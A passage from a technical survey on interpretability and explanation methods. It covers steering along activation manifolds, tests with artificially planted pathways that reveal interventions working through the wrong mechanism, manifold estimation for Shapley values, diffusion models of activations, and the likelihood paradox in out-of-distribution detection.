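If leaving the manifold causes problems, steering along it should work better. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions and averaged them over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day. The seven points lie in calendar order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through them. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each day. These averages also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

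They then moved the activations from one day's point to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly through the days in between, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the line unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

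The shape of the loop helps explain the jump. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so it would not clearly represent any of them.

The researchers ran the same experiment with months, letters and people's ages. The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the curve of outputs. It also shows how far steering took the outputs from that curve, averaged over the path. They measured this deviation with the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the probabilities p and q are identical.

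| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Departure when steering along the curve | Departure when steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Some of the correlation is built in, because the researchers supplied the order in which both curves pass through the days. A test in the opposite direction is more convincing. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. For weekdays, the path of activations they found matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

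The advantage of a curved path depends on how curved the manifold is. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers models between personas, found that the straight and curved paths are nearly the same where the manifold is almost flat. Oozeer and colleagues replaced the fitted curve with a learned measure of distance that doesn't need labelled days or a known order. The learned measure kept outputs closer to natural ones for weekdays and months, but did worse than earlier methods for letters and ages.

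A smooth curve through seven points also doesn't show that natural activations fill the gaps between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for such activations in the same model. On tens of thousands of web-page excerpts ending in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with empty arcs between them. Adding a time of day, as in "It was 11 pm on Monday", didn't fill the arcs either. It moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the loop, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" instead had an effect of similar size.

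When Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering at layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. At layer 28 the change was smoother, probably because activations so close to the output already represent the model's prediction. Most of the path that Wurgaft and colleagues call on-manifold therefore lies between natural states. Their results are good evidence that the curve is a better route than the straight line, but weaker evidence that the model represents anything halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

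### Planted pathways

In a real network, we usually don't know which successful interventions work through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding pathways of their own to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway has 24 units of the form

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The units are therefore silent on all these prompts and leave the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention can switch them on.

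One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to choose a singular or plural verb. An intervention succeeded if it changed the answer to the one for a paired prompt, such as one about a queen. Liu and Chen then switched off the planted pathway. If the answer changed back, the intervention had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They did this for 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-vector patches, mean differences of various strengths and several forms of DAS.

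Liu and Chen scored possible warning signs by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger shift. On the verb task, the AUROC for this distance never exceeded 0.62.

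Their own test measures an intervention's effect on later layers. For every neuron analysed in those layers, it records the range of values in natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the altered run with each of these neurons kept within its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. Harmless changes score zero because they have no effect on later neurons.

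The test works well if the pathway pushes individual neurons out of their natural range. Liu and Chen also built pathways that spread their effect over 128 existing neurons and keep each one in range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural. For these pathways, they tried moving the later activations to a local estimate of the natural manifold first. The table gives the AUROC scores on the gender task.

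| Model | Nearest natural activation, all pathways | Range test, out-of-range pathways | Range test, in-range pathways | Range test after moving to the manifold, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

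The high scores for out-of-range pathways are partly a result of the design. Entirely new units have a natural range of just zero, so forcing them into range is almost the same as switching them off, and Liu and Chen defined the correct answer by switching units off. The in-range pathways are the harder test, and no method detected them reliably in every model. A set of neurons can leave its manifold while each neuron stays within its usual range, just as 22 pets and a salary of 10,000 euros are each realistic on their own but not together.

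The experiment also shows a danger of searching for successful interventions. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with a planted out-of-range pathway, that pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer in 81% to 100% of successes on the gender task. DAS searches for any direction that changes the answer, and the planted one was often easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers reduced the share of such successes to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, it still found some successful interventions. Even with the penalty, at least 92% of those on the gender task relied mainly on out-of-range pathways.

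### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common such pathways are in unmodified networks, so Liu and Chen also applied the range test to the original models. They counted an intervention as suspicious if forcing neurons into their natural ranges reduced its effect by more than the model's typical preference for the right answer on ordinary prompts. With patching, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions were suspicious in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B at the sites they pooled.

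The exception was a form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found, or the one or four directions in which the activations vary most. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes were suspicious with one such direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four (about 30% each). On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were. All these suspicious successes came from changing the activations at the prompt's final token, and they involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range, not normally silent ones.

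These are only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the correct answer for an unmodified model. Forcing neurons into range can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the result. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of restricted search produced 2,232 successes, none of them suspicious. Liu and Chen think this is probably because the genuine signal extends over more directions than they had excluded.

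The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about failures that involve out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion flagged 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with some neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those with every neuron in range. If unmodified models have in-range pathways, this check would miss nearly all of them.

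### What to do about an off-manifold state

The suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B were 2.5 to 7 times further from the estimated manifold than whole-vector patches at the same place. In the planted models, however, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to the manifold than genuine successes. An intervention that leaves the manifold therefore needs further checks, but its distance from the manifold doesn't measure how much harm it has done.

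The *reward-lens* library (Nadaf, 2026), built for studying the reward models that score answers during language model training, also uses the size of a patch's effect. It flags a patch that lands far from natural activations, then labels it harmless if it has little effect on the score and harmful if it has a large one. The harmless label is reasonable for claims about the final score, at least in the contexts tested. The harmful label is less reliable because a genuinely successful patch also has a large effect. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, for example, both altered vectors change the decision, but only one does so through a silent unit.

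Comparing an intervention with a control can rule out some explanations of its effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) intervenes on the token position where the model Gemma 3 seems to store its confidence in an answer, and makes similar changes at the next position as a control. It also compares the size of the changes with the natural variation between prompts. The activations moved about as far from their usual values at both positions, but the effects on the model's stated confidence were very different. General disruption is therefore an unlikely cause, although a hidden pathway at the first position could still produce this result.

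Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure from natural activations that affects later layers, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. They also tried to prevent departures by adding a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from natural ones with the intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the interventions' accuracy. In a small artificial task, versions of DAS that stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

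For someone who only wants to control a model, it may not matter how the model normally works or whether any prompt would produce the same activations as the intervention. Finlayson and colleagues used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese. With one fixed strength, chosen on other examples, 74.8% of the next tokens on ordinary web text were Chinese. Adjusting the strength for each token to put its activations in the middle of the neighbouring basin raised the share to 77.9%.

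## Estimating where the manifold is

Keeping a query on the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. Except in artificial examples, nobody knows this exactly, so every on-manifold explanation relies on an estimate from a finite sample, usually the model's training data.

### Scoring a single point

Suppose two thermometers in one room have given four pairs of equal readings, at 20, 21, 22 and 25 degrees. We want to judge three new inputs. The pair (23.5, 23.5) is realistic, (21, 22) is a splice, and (100, 100) satisfies x₁ = x₂ but is far too hot for a room.

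| Input | Distance to nearest data point | Kernel density | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (23.5, 23.5) | 2.12 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| (21, 22) | 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.71 |
| (100, 100) | 106 | 0 | 0 |

A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on every data point (here with a standard deviation of 0.5) and averages the curves' heights at the query point. The splice scores as more realistic than (23.5, 23.5) on both this estimate and nearest-neighbour distance, because no readings fall between 22 and 25 degrees. The local outlier factor, a refinement of nearest-neighbour distance, reduces this problem by comparing a point's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own.

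More data would also help, but much less when there are many features. Taufiq and colleagues note that the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate shrinks as N^(−4/(4 + n)), where N is the number of examples and n the number of features. Halving the error takes about 3 times as many examples with two features, 11 times with ten, and 10⁵⁹ times with the 784 pixels of a digit image.

The last column comes from local principal component analysis, which takes the data points nearest to the query, finds the few directions in which they vary most, and measures the query's distance from the line or plane in those directions. It ranks the splice correctly but accepts (100, 100), because the fitted line extends indefinitely beyond the data. On a curved manifold, the neighbours must be close enough for the surface between them to be nearly flat. When the data vary along a single known quantity,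 researchers can fit a smooth curve instead, as *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) does for a language model's activations.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the version it restores from a few latent numbers. In the thermometer example, a linear autoencoder with one latent number finds the same line as principal component analysis, while a neural network can learn a curved surface. A network with too many latent numbers can also restore unrealistic inputs. Real inputs are restored badly if there are too few, so a large error may be caused by the autoencoder rather than the input.

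We can move a suspicious input towards the estimated manifold by adding noise to it and then removing the noise with a diffusion model. We need to add enough noise to remove the fault in the input, but not so much that the model returns a different input.

For their tests on real data, Taufiq and colleagues trained ManifoldShap's classifier to distinguish real rows from rows with some features altered at random. Such a classifier may fail on unrealistic inputs of kinds it did not see in training. Some altered rows are still realistic, but the classifier learns to reject them.

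### Learning the on-manifold value function

On-manifold Shapley values require v_on(S), the model's average output over data points that have the same values for the known features S. Frye and colleagues propose two ways to learn it when few data points match exactly.

Their generative method learns to fill in the withheld features. It trains a variational autoencoder on complete inputs, along with a masked encoder that sees the same inputs with the withheld features replaced by −1, a value that never occurs in the data. The masked encoder learns to predict the latent numbers that the ordinary encoder produces from the complete input. To estimate v_on(S), we draw latent numbers from the masked encoder, decode them into complete inputs, run f on each and average the outputs.

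Their supervised method trains a surrogate model that takes the known features and predicts f's output for the complete input. Since the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error, a surrogate that minimises this error estimates v_on(S) directly.

We can also use the squared error to compare estimates when v_on is unknown. An estimate's squared error is the error of the true v_on plus the mean squared difference between the estimate and v_on, and only the second part depends on the estimate. The table shows the errors on test data, with standard deviations over ten repetitions.

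| Data | Splicing | Generative | Supervised | Exact v_on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 | unknown |

For the drug data, subtracting 0.0436 gives the squared error in the value function itself. Its square root is about 0.14 for splicing, 0.10 for the generative method and 0.02 for the supervised one, where the outputs are probabilities. The generative method therefore removed only about half of the squared error that splicing causes.

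The supervised method was more accurate and more stable on all four datasets, and it needed about a tenth as many runs of the model for the same precision. The generative method is more flexible. It learns only about the data, so one generative model can help explain every classifier trained on those data, while each classifier needs its own surrogate. An analyst can also inspect the inputs the generative model fills in. Taufiq and colleagues object that training a surrogate is even harder than training the original model, because the surrogate has to make predictions from every possible set of features.

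### Rules from a database

Some constraints don't need to be estimated from examples, because the people who built the dataset wrote them down. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses such rules to restrict how Shapley values fill in withheld features. Many tables come from databases in which one column determines another. In the paper's example, a bank's table lists applicants' ages and life stages, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. If the known features include an age of 35, RelShap fills in "middle" as the life stage, whereas ordinary splicing might copy "older" from another row. RelShap collects these rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table, and the data.

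To test the method, Lee and colleagues built a model that outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. They added a term that depends on life stage but changes the output only for impossible combinations of age and life stage. With Kernel SHAP, a common way to compute off-manifold values, 31.8% of the feature sets led to an impossible combination, compared with 4.8% for an estimate of the conditional distribution, 5.1% for ManifoldShap and 0% for RelShap. RelShap always gave age the most credit. The other three methods gave life stage the most credit for a substantial share of applicants, and for Kernel SHAP this share grew with the size of the added term.

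The test favoured RelShap because the hidden term was active exactly where an input broke the rule. On nine other datasets, standard methods broke at least one rule for 64% to 93% of feature sets on average, depending on the method and on which rules counted. RelShap changed many feature rankings on these datasets, but nobody knows the correct rankings for most of them.

RelShap can also treat a coincidence in the sample as a rule. In one mode, it traces known values back to the original records. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so from that age alone RelShap fills in the applicant's employment and total spending, although another 35-year-old could have a different job. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that false rules found in small datasets would affect the explanations. Exact rules also can't exclude combinations that are only implausible, such as having 22 pets on an income of 10,000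 euros a year.

### A generative model of activations

Nobody writes down rules for a network's activations, but researchers can collect as many examples as they want by running a language model. Luo, Feng and colleagues trained diffusion models on a billion activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, 2026). They checked the results with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of points.

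| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations from the best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Real activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The diffusion model did better than the sparse autoencoder even though it started from pure noise, while the autoencoder started from real activations. Luo and colleagues call the generated activations nearly indistinguishable from real ones, based partly on a plot of the two directions with the most variation. But the distances between generated and real activations are more than twice those between two sets of real activations, so the estimate is still noticeably imperfect. The estimate improves predictably with more training computation. For the smaller Llama, each 60-fold increase halved the gap between the diffusion model's loss and its estimated minimum.

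They then used the diffusion model to correct steered activations. After adding a steering vector, they mixed the result with noise and removed the noise with the model in 20 steps. At the same strength of effect, the corrected activations produced more fluent text in tests with sentiment, personas and sparse autoencoder features. Another language model scored both fluency and effect.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might also indicate unusual activations, but they did not test this. Their model takes one token's vector at a time, so it could not detect the unnatural combinations that patching a whole vector produces, in which each vector is normal on its own.

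### Generators that join separate pieces

Brown and colleagues' comparison of image generators relied on the fact that a continuous generator cannot cover separate pieces of a manifold without producing points between them. *On the Need For Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves a version of this for noisy data. If the latent numbers come from fewer bell curves than the manifold has pieces, and the pieces are far enough apart relative to the noise, then the generator, however it is trained, must give substantial density to some points where the real density is low.

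They demonstrated the problem on three two-dimensional datasets: two half-moons, three spirals and two circles. On each, they trained one generator with as many bell curves as the dataset has pieces, and another with one fewer. They then moved points off the manifold by 0.2 and searched each generator's outputs for the one nearest to each moved point, which should have been the original point.

| Data | Average error, one bell curve too few | Average error, one per piece |
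|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few bell curves, the average error was more than three times the 0.2 by which the points had been moved, so the search usually made the error worse. Some searches stopped between the pieces, and others got stuck on the wrong piece. The second generator's searches also began on every piece in turn, so part of the improvement comes from better starting points. The remedy requires knowing how many pieces there are. Jang and colleagues used one bell curve per class, but a class can have several pieces, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

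This affects explanations that use such a generator to search or to fill in features. A counterfactual for a 4 could end at a shape between a 4 and a 9 that nobody would write, even though it counts as realistic under the generator.

### The likelihood paradox

Normalizing flows and some other generative models assign a probability density, or likelihood, to any input, but using low likelihood to identify off-manifold inputs can fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 pictures. It concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs like the training data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a result in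 which a flow gave the house number the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs containing one image from each dataset. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows the same effect for a flow trained on portraits of celebrities.

These models almost never generate house numbers, which makes the high likelihoods puzzling. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probability of generating something near a point depends on both the density there and the volume it covers. A model can give a region a very high density but almost no probability if the region is thin enough.

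Their example is a mixture of two bell curves in three dimensions. One represents the training data and resembles a sheet, with standard deviations σ, σ and ε, where ε is tiny. The other represents foreign data and resembles a thread, with standard deviations ε, σ and ε. If the thread has a share δ of the total probability, then

density at the thread's centre / density at the sheet's centre = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε).

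With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the density is 1,000 times higher on the thread than on the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread. The thread has fewer dimensions than the sheet, which would explain why the paradox arises when the foreign pictures are simpler than the training pictures and not when they are more complex.

This explains how the paradox is possible, but not why a model would place a thin region of high density exactly where pictures unlike its training data lie. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows mainly capture fine local patterns and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of pictures share. They propose accepting an input only if both its likelihood and the model's local intrinsic dimension there are high. This detector matched or beat the best earlier ones that used the same kinds of generative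 model.

Researchers are still looking for better remedies. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) adds more noise to an input the less it resembles stored training examples, which lowers the likelihood of foreign pictures. The method works even if the flow receives only noise instead of the picture, which suggests that much of its success comes from the comparison with stored examples and not from the flow. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses likelihoods from many points inside a generative model instead of a single total, and judges inputs in batches.

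The problem seems much smaller for tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. They measured how often each detector rated a normal row as more normal than an anomalous one. The flow averaged 86%, compared with 82% for the local outlier factor, 80% for an isolation forest and 77% for principal component analysis on the whole dataset. They attribute the difference from images to tabular data having fewer features and weaker correlations between them.

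They count a case as paradoxical only if most other detectors clearly outperform the flow. On one yeast dataset, the flow did worse than chance, but this did not count because many of the other detectors did too. Finding labelled anomalies also differs from recognising splices, because an anomaly can be a real case.

The paradox is a reason not to rely on a likelihood threshold alone when explaining images. Simple pictures tend to get high likelihoods, so a photograph with a large area painted over in one colour might pass the threshold.

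### Real cases that look unrealistic

An estimator can also reject real inputs. Taufiq and colleagues set their density threshold by choosing what share of held-out data should count as low-density. If that share is 1%, the estimate excludes about one real case in a hundred, and these are the most unusual ones.

Such a threshold can reject a far larger share of a minority than of a majority. Suppose 95% of applicants belong to one group and 5% to another, and that in each group two features follow bell curves with the same spread but centres far apart. The density around the smaller group's centre is a nineteenth of the density around the larger group's. A threshold that rejects 1% of all applicants rejects about 0.5% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one. If the smaller group made up 1% of applicants, a threshold with the same overall rejection rate would reject half of it.

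ManifoldShap is defined only for inputs inside the accepted region, so the applicants outside it would get no explanation. Other methods still explain them but have little data on similar people. A generative model, for example, may fill in a minority applicant's withheld features with values typical of the majority.

Excluding too many real cases from the estimated manifold also distorts the explanations of the remaining cases. Taufiq and colleagues tested a model that ignores x₂ on data where x₂ closely follows the sine of x₁. When the estimated manifold left out a fifth of the data, the Shapley values of x₂ were no longer centred on zero.

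### Explaining the model or the estimator

Lee and colleagues object that an explanation based on an estimated conditional distribution is only as accurate as the estimate, because errors in the estimate pass directly into the attributions. The explanation then reflects the estimator as well as the model.

These errors can be large even when the estimator is nearly right. Suppose a generative model of the equal-features data fills in a withheld feature with 0.9 times the known one, instead of the same value. At the point (1, 1), the model with weights (1, 1) still gets on-manifold Shapley values of (1, 1). The model with weights (−10, 12), which has the same outputs on all real data, gets (−0.1, 2.1), because the filled-in points lie slightly off the manifold and its output changes steeply in that direction.

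Frye and colleagues' supervised method avoids this problem because it runs f only on real data. The surrogates for the two models would learn from identical outputs, so any difference between them would come from chance in training. Both explanations could still be wrong in the same way.

One reply to the objection is to test the estimator on held-out data, as Frye and colleagues do with their squared error. An average over all cases can hide poor estimates for a small group, so it helps to compute the error separately for each group. If an estimator only accepts or rejects inputs, testing it on real held-out cases measures how often it wrongly rejects them. Measuring how often it wrongly accepts inputs requires examples known to be unrealistic, such as the impossible combinations that Lee and colleagues count.

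Researchers can also report how far the queried points lie from the data. This distance needs a baseline, and Luo and colleagues give one, the distance between two sets of real activations. Even with a baseline, distance is a poor guide to harm, as Liu and Chen showed in tests on planted pathways.

Another check is to repeat the explanation with several estimators. Taufiq and colleagues did this with density models of different quality, using 50 correlated features and a model whose output depended only on x₁ inside the manifold. ManifoldShap ranked x₁ first for 78% to 80% of points as training reduced the error of the density estimate from 395 to 64, and for 81% with the true density. A method that weights outputs by density ranked x₁ first for at most 18% of points, even with the true density, so its poor results did not come from the estimator.

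Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence when they all learn from the same sample, because they may share its gaps. For example, if they learned only from LendingClub's borrowers, they could all treat the company's rejected applicants as unrealistic.
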